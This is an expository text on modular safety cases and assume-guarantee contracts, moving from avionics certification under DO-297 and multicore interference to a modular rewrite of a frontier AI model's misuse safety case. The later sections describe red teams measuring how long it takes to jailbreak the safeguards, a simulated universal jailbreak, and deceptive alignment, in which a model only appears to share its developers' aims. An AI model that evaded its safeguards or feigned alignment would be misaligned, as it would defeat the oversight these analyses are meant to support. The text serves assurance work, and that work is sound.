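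McGeorge and Glomsrud use the same structure to look for risks. For each contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption is true. For each refinement, they ask whether the supporting statement could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. To answer these questions, engineers need both the contracts and a model of the chosen design that shows what each part can do and which parts control which. Without the model, failures that arise from interactions between parts would be very hard to find.

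### What the proof leaves to evidence

The theorem behind these methods is conditional. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) likewise explains that engineers can verify a specification by checking contracts against each other, but need additional evidence to assure that the system behaves accordingly. The evidence for Nešić and colleagues' three strategies varies a good deal in how hard it is to produce.

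Software can check the formulas for configurations automatically. The steps between contracts are harder to check in general, because engineers may be unable to put both the guarantee and the assumption into formal language. Nešić and colleagues report that in the Scania system the two were mostly identical or obviously matched. But one of the pairs they call obvious does not match as printed. The guarantee is that a message with the fuel estimate goes out every 90 milliseconds, and the assumption is that one arrives every 60, so in 180 milliseconds the receiver would expect three messages and get two. This may be a misprint, but it is a good reason to check even the steps that look trivial.

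Evidence is hardest to get for the smallest components. Formal proof works for some simple safety-critical software, but industry doesn't use it widely, so most of this evidence comes from tests. In logic, a component either meets its contract or doesn't, but a test can't show that it always will. Suppose a sensor's contract limits its error to 1 degree. If engineers take 3,000 independent readings and none exceeds that limit, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one reading in 1,000 will. A sensor that takes a reading every second could still break its contract up to about 86 times a day.

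Nešić and colleagues conclude that their method makes integration tests unnecessary because testing each component separately is enough. This follows from the theorem only if the contracts cover everything that matters and the component tests are conclusive. The Ariane 5 accident is a strong reason to keep integration tests, since the inertial unit had passed its component tests.

One component may have two contracts, for instance one for accuracy and one for response time. To merge them, engineers take the union (∪) of the assumptions and the intersection (∩) of the widened guarantees. Kastenbaum and colleagues do this correctly in their Coq code, but the formula in the article's text swaps the two symbols. The machine-checked proof covers only the code, so it could not catch this error. Someone who copied the printed formula would accept a component that met only one of its two guarantees.

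The logic also cannot show that the top contract is the right one. Nešić and colleagues rely mostly on manual review to judge whether an accuracy of 7% is enough to keep drivers from running out of fuel.

It also cannot reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. Benveniste and colleagues list failure modes, failure rates and interference through shared resources as typical omissions from specifications passed between companies. They argue that engineers find more of these omissions when they have to state their assumptions, which is plausible, but engineers may still miss some. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave the completeness of contracts to specialists in each field. They add that knowing whether a component's assumptions are complete requires strong knowledge of its technology, which emerges only from fully assuring the component. Engineers may therefore discover a missing assumption only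 after other teams have built their modules on the contract.

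## DO-297: accepting avionics modules and applications step by step

When several companies build parts of one avionics system, an aviation authority has to decide how much of their separate work it can accept before the system is complete. DO-297 is the main guidance on this question for civil aircraft. RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, developed it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and published it on 8 November 2005. EUROCAE's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development, Guidance and Certification Consideration* (2007) is the European edition, numbered ED-124. It sets out objectives, processes and activities for building up assurance in stages, until an IMA system is ready for approval on an aircraft.

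DO-297 appeared four years after Kelly's report, but it does not require a safety case, GSN or argument modules. The applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, submits plans, test results and summaries to show that it has met each objective. The guidance leaves mostly implicit why meeting these objectives is enough to make an aircraft safe. The applicant could still use the same evidence in an argument module such as Kelly's NonInterfArg.

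The word "module" also has a different meaning in DO-297, where it refers to a piece of hardware or software that provides resources to applications. One or more modules make up a platform.

### Its standing with the two regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. Both accept DO-297, with their own additions, as one way to comply with their rules, and both let applicants propose another.

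The American document is AC 20-170, the FAA's circular *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013). In June 2024, the FAA's web page on forthcoming guidance, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, still listed the replacement, AC 20-170A, as "planned for 2021". The draft of AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, would cancel the 2013 edition. It is undated, but the feedback form at the back is from January 2025. The draft is not listed in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, so the comment period is presumably over, although this does not show that the FAA has issued a final version.

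The European document is EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), and much of the American draft follows its wording. AMC 20-170 applies when companies independently develop and verify several applications on one platform, or when an applicant wants credit for work on the parts. A single application on somebody else's platform counts as a traditional federated system, but the guidance begins to apply if the aircraft maker later adds a second application from another team.

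### The six tasks

DO-297 divides acceptance into six tasks. Suppose an aircraft has a computer cabinet running three applications: a brake monitor that measures the temperature of the wheel brakes, a warning system for the crew, and a fuel balancer that pumps fuel between tanks. One company builds the platform, three others write the applications, an integrator combines them with the platform, and the aircraft maker installs the result.

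**Task 1** covers the module or platform. The platform developer builds the shared resources and the mechanisms that protect them, such as partitioning and health monitoring, which detects and handles faults. The developer also supplies a user guide that documents the services and the conditions for using them. The credit from this task lets application suppliers rely on the platform's verification instead of repeating it. According to EASA, the applicant could support the completion of this task with a final review of the module's hardware and software and acceptance of the summaries of that work. The task does not establish whether the platform suits a particular aircraft.

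In **Task 2**, each supplier states the processor time, memory and other resources its application needs and the constraints it runs under, then verifies that the application keeps to the platform's conditions of use. This earns credit for the application on that platform, but somebody still has to check it together with the other applications.

In **Task 3 (the IMA system)**, the integrator allocates the resources, configures the platform and verifies that the applications together keep to the conditions of use. Three applications that each need 40% of the same processor could all pass Task 2 but fail Task 3, because together they need 120%.

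EASA allows the applicant to integrate and verify applications one at a time if it takes into account the platform's partitioning and resource management. One passage in DO-297 could be read more strictly, as requiring the integrator always to test with the full set of applications loaded. Under that reading, the method would lose much of its value, because every new application would mean testing all the old ones again.

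In **Task 4**, the aircraft maker installs the system in the aircraft, connects it to the real sensors, controls and displays, and shows the authority that the aircraft complies with the rules. The work is much the same as for a federated system. If the applicant wants to skip some ground or flight tests because of earlier work, it has to explain why in its certification plan. Most of the task must be repeated for another type of aircraft.

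**Task 5** covers changes. Whoever changes a module or application analyses the effect on the resource allocation, the platform and the applications. The companies must have agreed beforehand how to tell each other about changes. They then put the changed part back into the system and repeat the affected verification, including regression tests, which are old tests rerun to check whether the change broke something. Credit for the parts that the change doesn't affect remains valid.

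**Task 6** covers the reuse of a module or application in a new project, together with its earlier evidence. The applicant remains fully responsible for this evidence and has to show that it is valid in the new setting. EASA may then agree to a shorter demonstration, for example one that doesn't repeat the reviews of the software's development and verification. DO-297 recommends that developers prepare for reuse during Tasks 1 and 2, when they can still record the necessary data easily.

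The division into tasks is a suggestion. Applicants may move objectives from one task to another if they show that they have left none out. The FAA's 2013 circular applies equally when a single company fills every role, although such a company has fewer boundaries at which information can get lost.

### Acceptance is not certification

DO-297 defines acceptance as the authority's acknowledgement that a module, application or system complies with its defined requirements. Incremental acceptance means collecting credit toward certification from several such findings. The FAA regards acceptance as very similar to its ordinary way of finding compliance, with two main differences: each stage ends in some form of recognition, such as a signed letter or a stamped data sheet, and the goal is credit for a future project.

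Certification is a decision about an aircraft or engine. The FAA wrote its circular for the applicant at that level and warns that it is not intended as guidance solely for the developer of a platform or application. Accepting a component is a separate decision, and it can be correct even if the whole system is unsafe. An authority could have correctly accepted Ariane 5's inertial unit because it complied with its defined requirements, but the rocket would still have failed.

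The regulators differ over acceptance letters for components. The FAA's 2013 circular devotes a chapter to them, while EASA rejects them because its legal system does not provide for them. EASA also has no means of transferring credit from one aircraft's certification to another's, so a company can reuse the evidence from the first project but not the authority's verdict on it.

EASA's formal alternative is an ETSO authorisation, which a manufacturer can obtain for a piece of equipment independently of any aircraft. One kind covers a platform. Another covers applications already integrated on an authorised platform, and is classed as open if developers can still add applications and closed if they cannot. The FAA's draft has the same arrangement but no section on acceptance letters.

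| What has the authorisation | Tasks with credit | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Platform only | Task 1 | Tasks 2 and 3, and anything put off until Task 4 |
| Platform with applications, open class | Task 1, and Task 2 for applications that later changes leave alone | Task 2 for new or changed applications, Task 3, and proof that the function meets the system's safety requirements |
| Platform with applications, closed class | Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Justifying how far the credit extends |

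In all three cases, the aircraft applicant remains responsible for showing that the equipment is properly installed and used within its limits. EASA states that an authorisation does not by itself ensure that a platform is technically adequate for the system it will join.

The closed class receives the most credit because it lacks the flexibility that made IMA attractive. EASA describes closed equipment as equivalent to a conventional authorised article, so it is close to the sealed box of a federated system. An airline that wants to add functions over the years needs the open class and has to redo more of the work each time.

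### Conditions of use as assumptions, partitioning as a guarantee

The conditions that a platform developer hands over are called the usage domain. EASA defines it as an exhaustive list of conditions, such as configuration settings and usage rules, that the module's users must respect. If they comply, the module's characteristics in the user guide remain "at the levels guaranteed by the manufacturer". This is in effect an assume-guarantee contract, with the usage domain as the assumption and the documented characteristics as the guarantee.

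The application supplier makes a similar promise in the other direction:

| Supplier | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Platform developer | The integrator and the applications respect the usage domain | Services, performance and isolation at the documented levels |
| Application supplier | The platform provides the requested time, memory and data | The application does its job and respects the usage domain |

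The platform's most important guarantee is robust partitioning, which has to isolate the applications from each other to the same degree as a federated system. This isolation has to hold in all circumstances, including hardware failures, design errors and anomalous behaviour. Rushby likewise demanded that contracts used for certification also hold under abnormal conditions.

The two rows of the table depend on each other, which could make the reasoning circular. Suppose the usage domain prohibited applications from writing outside their own memory, and the platform guaranteed isolation only if they all complied. A faulty application that wrote outside its memory would then void the guarantee just when the other applications needed it. A guarantee of robust partitioning should therefore depend only on conditions that the integrator can establish before the flight, such as the settings in a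 configuration table, or that the platform enforces itself, such as a limit on memory.

EASA says isolation relies mostly on partitioning, proper allocation of shared resources, and fault containment, which stops a fault from spreading. If the processor breaks down, every application on it stops, however well the platform separated them. A spare module of the same design may not help, because identical modules can share a design error. EASA lists such errors among its concerns, and Ariane 5 lost both of its inertial units to one.

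The conditions include the module's environmental usage domain, which is the range of temperature, vibration, electromagnetic fields and so on for which its developer has qualified it. EASA wants the applicant to consider the conditions inside the cabinet and every arrangement of modules that the cabinet allows. For example, a module qualified up to 55°C might run at 50°C beside an empty slot and at 60°C between two heavily loaded modules. The second arrangement would be outside the module's usage domain, even though none of the three modules had a defect.

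EASA had to loosen DO-297 to allow contracts of this kind. The guidance says engineers should validate each level of requirements before moving to the one below. Read strictly, this would prevent anyone from developing a platform before the aircraft's functions are known. EASA therefore also allows engineers to work upwards from the platform, as long as they later confirm that the system respects the platform's rules and that those rules satisfy the system's requirements.

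A platform developer can list only the conditions it knows about, as Graydon and Bate's warning about unstated assumptions implies, so a usage domain may fall short of the exhaustive list its definition requires. An integrator who meets every listed condition has strong evidence that the platform will behave as documented, but still has a reason to test the finished system.

### Replacing the brake monitor

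Suppose the supplier of the brake monitor in the cabinet writes a new version after the aircraft has entered service. The platform runs the applications one after another on a single processor core, in a cycle that repeats every 100 milliseconds. All the figures here are invented:

| Application | Window in each cycle | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|
| Brake monitor, old version | 0 to 15 ms | 10 ms |
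| Warning system | 15 to 45 ms | 26 ms |
| Fuel balancer | 45 to 85 ms | 35 ms |
| Unused | 85 to 100 ms | |

The new version needs at most 12 milliseconds, so it fits into the old window. Its supplier verifies the new software and shows that it stays within the usage domain. The integrator confirms that the allocation is unchanged, loads the new version and runs regression tests. The platform keeps its Task 1 credit. The fuel balancer keeps its Task 2 credit because the platform prevents the new software from reaching the balancer's memory or running into its window. DO-297 calls a system composable if integrating a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of an application already there. The aircraft maker still needs approval for the changed aircraft, but can refer to the analysis instead of repeating every test.

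The warning system is different because it uses the brake monitor's data. Suppose the monitor's old version sent a temperature every cycle and the new one sends it every second cycle. If the warning system treats a missing temperature as a failed sensor, it will report a fault every 200 milliseconds, even though both programs work as their suppliers intended.

Partitioning cannot prevent this, because the data travel along an intended connection. EASA makes an exception for such functional coupling when it describes how independently companies can verify applications. The integrator has to compare the two applications' contracts and test the applications together.

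Now suppose the new version needs 18 milliseconds instead of 12. It no longer fits in its window, but the cycle has 15 unused milliseconds, so the integrator extends the first window by 3 and starts the other two 3 milliseconds later. The fuel balancer still gets its 40 milliseconds, but it starts at 48 milliseconds instead of 45 and may finish as late as 83 milliseconds into the cycle instead of 80. If the fuel sensors take their readings at the start of the cycle and the pump must receive its command within 82 milliseconds of a reading, the balancer can now miss that deadline. The integrator then has to reopen the balancer's timing evidence, even though its supplier has changed nothing.

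It might be better to leave the first window alone and give the brake monitor 3 more milliseconds at the end of the cycle. The other applications then keep their windows, and only the brake monitor's results arrive later, so the change stays closer to what Kelly calls local. How far a change spreads therefore depends partly on the integrator's choices.

The schedule can also contain errors. EASA wants companies to treat configuration data like other software, as rigorously as the component that uses them. If a program generates the schedule and nobody would otherwise notice a mistake in it, the company has to qualify that program too. For equipment at the highest assurance level, the program needs the highest of five qualification levels, because one wrong entry in the schedule could undo the separation that all the applications rely on.

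### When several cores share one memory

The example assumed that only one application runs at a time. A multicore processor has several cores on one chip, and each can run a different program at the same time. The cores usually share the main memory and the connection to it, and often a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data), so a program on one core can slow down a program on another without touching its data.

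Suppose the new brake monitor's 12 milliseconds consist of 6 milliseconds of calculation and 6 milliseconds for 100,000 main memory accesses at 60 nanoseconds each. If programs on the other cores use the memory heavily, each access may have to wait and take 150 nanoseconds. The accesses then take 15 milliseconds and the whole program takes 21, which overruns its 15-millisecond window. The shared cache can make this worse, because data from other cores may push out the brake monitor's data, which it then has to fetch from main memory again. If this raises the number of accesses to 140,000, the total rises to 27 milliseconds.

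On a single core, the platform could guarantee an application enough time by reserving a window for it. Here the brake monitor has its window and its own memory area but still finishes late. This also violates the contract algebra's assumption that joining components adds no new behaviour, since the program never took 21 milliseconds when it ran alone. A new version of one application can now slow down applications on every other core by using the memory more heavily.

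EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) is the European guidance for this problem, and the FAA issued a matching circular, AC 20-193, in 2024. EASA's document uses DO-297's definition of determinism, which requires a predictable and repeatable outcome within a specific period of time. It also distinguishes asymmetric multi-processing, where each task stays permanently on one core and each core has its own operating system, from bound multi-processing, where tasks also stay on particular cores but share one operating system. Both arrangements make it easier to tell which programs can run at the same time, but neither gives each core a separate main memory.

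Under the two circulars, the applicant has to identify the interference channels, which are the shared parts of the chip through which software on one core can disturb software on another, and verify the measures against them. The applicant also has to show that the software's combined demands stay within what the chip can supply. If the platform robustly partitions both its resources and its time, the applicant may verify each application and determine its longest running time separately. Without such partitioning, the applicant has to test applications that are open to interference while they run together in their final configuration. Replacing one of them could then mean new timing tests for the rest, which incremental acceptance was meant to avoid.

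DO-297 does not cover any of this because it predates the use of multicore processors in avionics, as Matthews and VanderLeest (2021) point out in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*. They keep the definition of incremental acceptance and work out how engineers can verify the platform and each hosted application independently on a multicore system.

This works only if the platform's contract guarantees a limit on interference. The platform could, for instance, reserve part of the cache for each core and limit how often each core may use main memory. If these limits ensure that a visit never takes longer than 80 nanoseconds, the brake monitor needs at most 6 + 8 = 14 milliseconds and fits its window. Its supplier can test this without the other applications by running an artificial program on the other cores that uses memory as heavily as the limits allow.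 The integrator can later replace one of those applications without new timing tests of the brake monitor, as long as the limits stay the same.

The limits may slow down an application that needs a lot of memory traffic, even when the other cores are idle, and every window has to allow for the worst permitted delay. The guarantee also depends on the developer finding every interference channel. If the developer overlooks a part of the chip that the cores share, the limits and the artificial program may not cover it.

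### Savings and remaining work

Companies and regulators expected incremental acceptance to save effort, but there is little public evidence of how much it saves. When EASA proposed its guidance in 2017, it expected certification to become more efficient and transparent and to bring economic benefits. Neither the final European text nor the FAA's draft gives a figure for the saving, and the British trial did not measure it. The case for the method therefore still rests mainly on its logic and on regulators offering the credit.

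The remaining work is easier to document. In a handbook on integrating IMA systems, the FAA recalls that integration was once a "rather simplistic activity" in which engineers compiled the software, linked it and loaded it onto its own computer. With shared resources, the companies need to know their commitments to each other, and the handbook is meant to inform them of these. IMA thus moves effort from the verification of each application to the boundaries between them. Wilson and Preyssler (2009), in *Incremental certification and Integrated Modular Avionics*, add that following the usual standards for avionics software and for partitioned operating systems does not guarantee that applications of different criticality can run together. Both standards may be necessary, but somebody still has to show that this combination works. (Wilson and Preyssler worked for Wind River, which sells operating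 systems for such platforms.)

Some work continues after acceptance. Suppose the platform developer discovers that a timer in its operating system occasionally runs slow. EASA expects the applicant to evaluate the defect's effect on every aircraft function that uses the timer, whereas in a federated system the report would concern only one function. If the remedy is a workaround, such as a rule that applications must compare two timers, the applicant has to document it in the user guide, show that it is effective and make sure every affected application has adopted it. In terms of contracts, the developer has weakened a guarantee or added a condition to the usage domain, and applications that complied with the old conditions may not comply with the new ones.

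## A misuse safety case for a frontier model, rewritten as modules

In avionics, partitioning gives each application a boundary that the platform enforces, and argument modules can follow the same boundaries. A trained AI model has no comparable internal boundaries, so anyone writing its safety case has to choose where to divide the argument. Safety cases have so far been divided by type of argument, by subject, by hazard and by stage of development, mostly without stating what each part needs from the others.

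### How authors divide AI safety cases

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments that a developer could include in a safety case and rates each for practicality, strength and how well it would scale to very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides misuse cases into inability cases, which argue that the model can't give dangerous help, and control cases, which argue that mitigations prevent misuse of a model that can. A developer turns to a control case when the inability case no longer holds, so the two are alternatives, not modules of one argument.

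The University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is closer to Kelly's architecture. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues draw it with GSN's modular features in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Its four parts cover ethics, the safety of the whole system, AI models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models.

Habli and colleagues have a good reason to separate the model from the system. One of Google DeepMind's definitions of a dangerous capability refers to a non-expert who causes severe harm with the model's help. As they point out, this definition covers more than the model, because the harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and access to resources. The model and the system still depend on each other. In a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, for example, the clinical claim that it rarely recommends an unnecessary drug depends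 on how the developers penalised such recommendations in training.

Habli and colleagues want engineers to be able to trace these connections. Their outline gives each part a subject and a set of published patterns to build on, but it doesn't list the claims that each part offers to other parts or needs from them. The modules are therefore linked without contracts that a reader could check.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call their method composable, but in a different sense. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence in them into types. Writers can build a safety case from templates, which are blueprints for an argument, and patterns, which are reusable fragments for recurring problems such as frequent model updates. These templates and patterns help a team write an argument, but they don't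 ensure that two finished arguments fit together, because two teams can follow the same template and still assume different languages or tools.

The types cannot serve as module boundaries either, because Lee and colleagues intend them to overlap. The part of their approach most useful for contracts is the advice to write conditional claims, which state the context, limits of control and capabilities the writer assumes. An interface would need the same information.

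Feakins and colleagues use a single GSN argument, without modules, to argue that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Each branch has headings for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, which fits their objection to judging the stages of development separately. But a change in training could affect both branches, and there would be no contract showing which claims to recheck.

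### The original misuse case

Finding out whether contracts could work takes a more detailed argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) provide one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could give novices meaningful help toward large-scale harm. This rules out an inability case, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

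The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of risks, X, above a threshold, T. A novice is somebody with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The argument has the following main claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| C1: The assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway, Y | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
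| C2.1: The developer corrects the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is too high | Written policies |
| C2.2: The evaluations do not underestimate the risk one month ahead | Tests of the safeguards, a model of the risk, simulations and expert judgement |
| C2.3: The estimated risk is below T | The results for C2.2 |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them |

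The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers. It also verifies users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report jailbreaks (inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse). Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks.

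To test this, the developer hires a red team, whose members try to get answers to a prepared set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. Bans would leave the members less time to look for jailbreaks, so the main test replaces each ban with a time penalty. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by finding ways to open new accounts. For example, if a tester works for 190 hours and earns six bans, and opening a new account takes 10 hours, the tester's total is 250 hours.

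A formula converts these times into risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The developer calculates R with the assistant and subtracts R without it. (The printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

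Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. Suppose an attempt requires 50 answers and a novice can use three a day, so it takes about 17 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days, the attempt takes 42 days. If 80% of attempts last at least 17 days but only 8% last 42 days, the safeguards prevent 90% of the attempts that would otherwise get all 50 answers from doing so. The risk with the assistant falls by the same proportion if nobody can succeed without all the answers and everyone who has them is equally likely to succeed.

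Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose conservative versions of all of them. They use it to simulate the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month would act in time. That result depends on the parameters they chose, and they describe the one-month limit as arbitrary.

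### Four modules

The regrouping below is an original construction and not a proposal by Clymer and colleagues. It divides their argument into four GSN modules:

| Module | Public goals | What it needs from other modules |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Without safeguards, the assistant improves a novice's chances by no more than a stated amount; only pathway Y matters (C1); a novice can use at most three answers a day | The tools offered to users are the ones in the capability tests |
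| Safeguard performance | Evading the safeguards takes a novice at least a stated time | At most three useful answers a day; the service runs the tested safeguards |
| Deployment conditions | The service keeps to listed languages and tools; the tested safeguards stay in place (C3); the developer corrects problems within a month (C2.1); novices are no more numerous or persistent than stated | Nothing |
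| Interactions | The expected harm stays below T (C0) | The claims of the other three modules |

The top-level claim is in the interactions module because the risk depends on both the model's capability and the safeguards. This module also contains the risk formula, the simulations and the claim that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in service. If that last claim is false, both the capability tests and the red team's results are unreliable.

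The limit of three useful answers a day is easy to overlook because the original puts it in a note on one item of evidence. In deployment, the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who found a jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next patch. The safeguards would then look weaker than they are against a novice who needs only a few answers a day, so in the tests the developer also patches after every three answers.

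Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative because they assume that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, a jailbreak in service might yield ten useful answers before the next patch, but a tester would get only three. The test would then overstate the protection. The safeguards result therefore depends on a claim about novices, and the modular version has to list that claim as a goal requiring support.

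The regrouping leaves the gaps in the original unfilled. Feakins and colleagues include this paper among the safety cases that cover development in little detail or not at all. For example, none of the four modules contains an argument about which data the developer removed before training. A fifth module could contain one, but the modules on capability and safeguards would depend heavily on it.

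### One contract in full

The interactions module needs a minimum for the time it takes to evade the safeguards, and the safeguard module offers one. This contract records the match, with invented figures:

| | Goal requiring support | Public goal that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Interactions | Safeguard performance |
| Claim | A novice needs at least 200 hours of evasion to get 50 useful answers on pathway Y | A novice needs at least 250 hours of evasion to get 50 useful answers on pathway Y |
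| Model version | Release 4, with daily patches | Release 4, with daily patches |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish | English, French, Spanish and German |
| Tools | None | None |
| Attacker effort | One novice with less than $30,000 | Testers with more skill than a novice, $30,000 each and up to 400 hours |
| Period | The coming month | Tests that continue throughout the deployment |
| Confidence | At least 95% | 95% |

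The contract also cites two claims argued in other modules. The limit of three useful answers a day comes from the capability module, and the lists of languages and tools come from the deployment module.

The justification for the match has five steps:

1. Both claims concern the same release under the same patching procedure.
2. The tests included every language the service accepts. German is an unused extra, but if the service also accepted Portuguese, the contract would fail for the same reason as SCSC's Monday-to-Friday example.
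3. Neither claim covers an assistant with tools.
4. The testers have at least a novice's skill, money and information, so a novice should need at least as long as they did. Each tester could work for up to 400 hours, which is long enough to check a figure of 250.
5. The offered figure exceeds the required one by 50 hours. This margin allows for some deterioration while the developer corrects a problem.

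Step 4 depends on whether the safeguard module provides the testers' average time or their fastest. If three testers take 150, 250 and 350 hours, the average is 250, but one of them got the answers in less than the required 200. The claim of "at least 250 hours" would hold only if the fastest tester took 250 hours, or if there were an argument that the fast tester was far more skilled than any novice. Clymer and colleagues claim only that the testers are more competent on average than individual novices, so an exceptionally able novice could still be faster.

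The second step needs support from the deployment module. A general-purpose model may answer in unlisted languages, so the developer has to show that the service rejects them. In the avionics example, a configuration table could exclude an unlisted application from the processor. But a filter that recognises languages can make mistakes, so the deployment module would need evidence of how often it does.

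### Three changes

Kelly's categories for how far a change spreads can now be applied to the four modules. The developer replaces one of the classifiers, releases a new version of the model, or gives the assistant access to tools:

| Change | Modules to revise | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A new output classifier, with the same measured performance | Safeguard performance | Local |
| A new release of the model | Model capability, safeguard performance, interactions | Architectural |
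| Access to web search and program execution | All four | Architectural |

Replacing the output classifier is a local change only if "the same measured performance" refers to the safeguards as a whole. Suppose the input classifier and the old output classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, and their errors are independent. Together they miss one in a hundred. The new output classifier may also miss one in ten, but if it misses the same requests as the input classifier, the pair misses one in ten. Testing the new classifier alone would not reveal this, so the red team has to test all the safeguards together again.

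The red team also has to look for new jailbreaks. Apart from the routine patches, Clymer's hypothetical developer doesn't train safeguards on the red team's requests, since this could produce safeguards that stop familiar attacks but not others. If the repeated test again gives 250 hours, the contract stays valid and the developer only has to update the evidence in the safeguard module.

Some changes to safeguards affect other modules. A new identity check changes how hard it is to replace a banned account, which the safeguard module covers. If the check also changes who can open an account, the deployment module needs revision too, so the change is non-local.

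A new release of the model invalidates the capability tests and the contract, whose context names release 4. It also invalidates the safeguard evidence, because the assistant's training to refuse requests is part of the model. The interactions module then needs new calculations based on the new capability and safeguard results. The deployment module can stay unchanged if it refers to the current release through an away context instead of naming it. Even an update for an unrelated purpose requires new tests, because retraining a model for one task can change its behaviour in others.

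Much of the argument's wording may survive, as in Graydon and Bate's template, which has gaps for new test results, but the developer has to produce most of the evidence again. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's owner can update it without notice, so a company that builds on another firm's model may not know that its evidence has expired.

The daily patches make this harder for Clymer's developer too. They retrain the assistant, so on a strict reading the safeguards cause an architectural change every day. The contract avoids this by treating release 4 and its patches as one version, and relies on continuous testing to detect any patch that makes things worse. The resulting guarantee is weaker than one for a fixed version, because the effect of a bad patch is unknown until the red team finds it.

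Tools affect every module:

- **Model capability.** The tests without tools no longer show how much the assistant can help a novice. Pathways that the experts had dismissed may become relevant, so C1 needs a new assessment.
- **Safeguard performance.** The classifiers check the user's requests and the assistant's answers. The developer has to show that they also cover what passes between the assistant and its tools. The limit of three useful answers a day may no longer hold if the assistant does more of the work.
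- **Deployment conditions.** The list of tools changes, and so may the time available to correct a problem.
- **Interactions.** The risk formula assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. Part of the argument that its tested behaviour is representative also assumes that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously. Both assumptions are less plausible for an assistant that can act through tools.

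The developer could limit how many modules a new tool affects by testing in advance with the tools it expects to add. If the original contexts covered web search under stated restrictions, turning it on under those restrictions might affect only the deployment module. This would follow Kelly's advice to make contexts as broad as the argument allows, but it requires more testing before the first release.

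Kelly estimated that modifying an avionics application would leave 13 of 14 modules unaffected. In this safety case, only a change to the classifier comes close to leaving that many modules unaffected. Modules would still save work if the developer changes classifiers much more often than models or tools, but they would save less on changes to models and tools, which have the most effect on what the assistant can do.

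### How doubts add up

The contract requires 95% confidence in one claim, but the top-level claim depends on several being true at once. Suppose the argument needs four claims, one from each module, and each has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the chances add up to 20% and the developer can guarantee only 80% confidence that all four are true. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. It would be as high as 95% only if all four claims failed in exactly the same circumstances.

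Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call the two calculations "sum of doubts" and "product". They applied both to part of a safety case which argues that a model cannot provide dangerous help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its main claim required 99.3% confidence in each component by either method. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete case.

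If doubts are summed, each of the four modules would need 98.75% confidence. But a module's public goal rests on claims inside the module, and the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues has eleven claims at the lowest level. At 95% confidence in each, the developer could guarantee only 45% confidence that all of them are true, or about 57% if they are independent. An undivided case has the same problem, but modules can make it harder to see if the interface gives a confidence figure without the doubts behind it.

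A modest number of extra tests can reduce some of these doubts. In the earlier sensor example, engineers needed about 3,000 faultless readings for 95% confidence and would need about 4,400 for 98.75%. But no amount of extra testing can give the same assurance that the red team resembles real novices or that the experts have found every pathway.

A developer can also gain confidence by weakening the claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the strength of a claim from confidence in the argument for it. The safeguard module could publish two claims, one of at least 250 hours with 95% confidence and one of at least 200 hours with 99% confidence. The interactions module requires only 200 hours, so the contract should use the second claim.

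Barrett and colleagues caution that their result holds for independent claims that must all be true. Several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. But two arguments based on the same red team's work would not be independent, and the modules would have to show that they share this evidence.

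### Recording the doubts themselves

Barrett and colleagues also record specific doubts, called defeaters, because the next team can't work out from a percentage what to investigate. They follow Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby. A defeater is a reason a claim, an item of evidence or a step in the argument may be wrong. The developer tries to refute it, or changes the system or the argument to remove it. The developer has to justify any remaining doubt as a residual risk.

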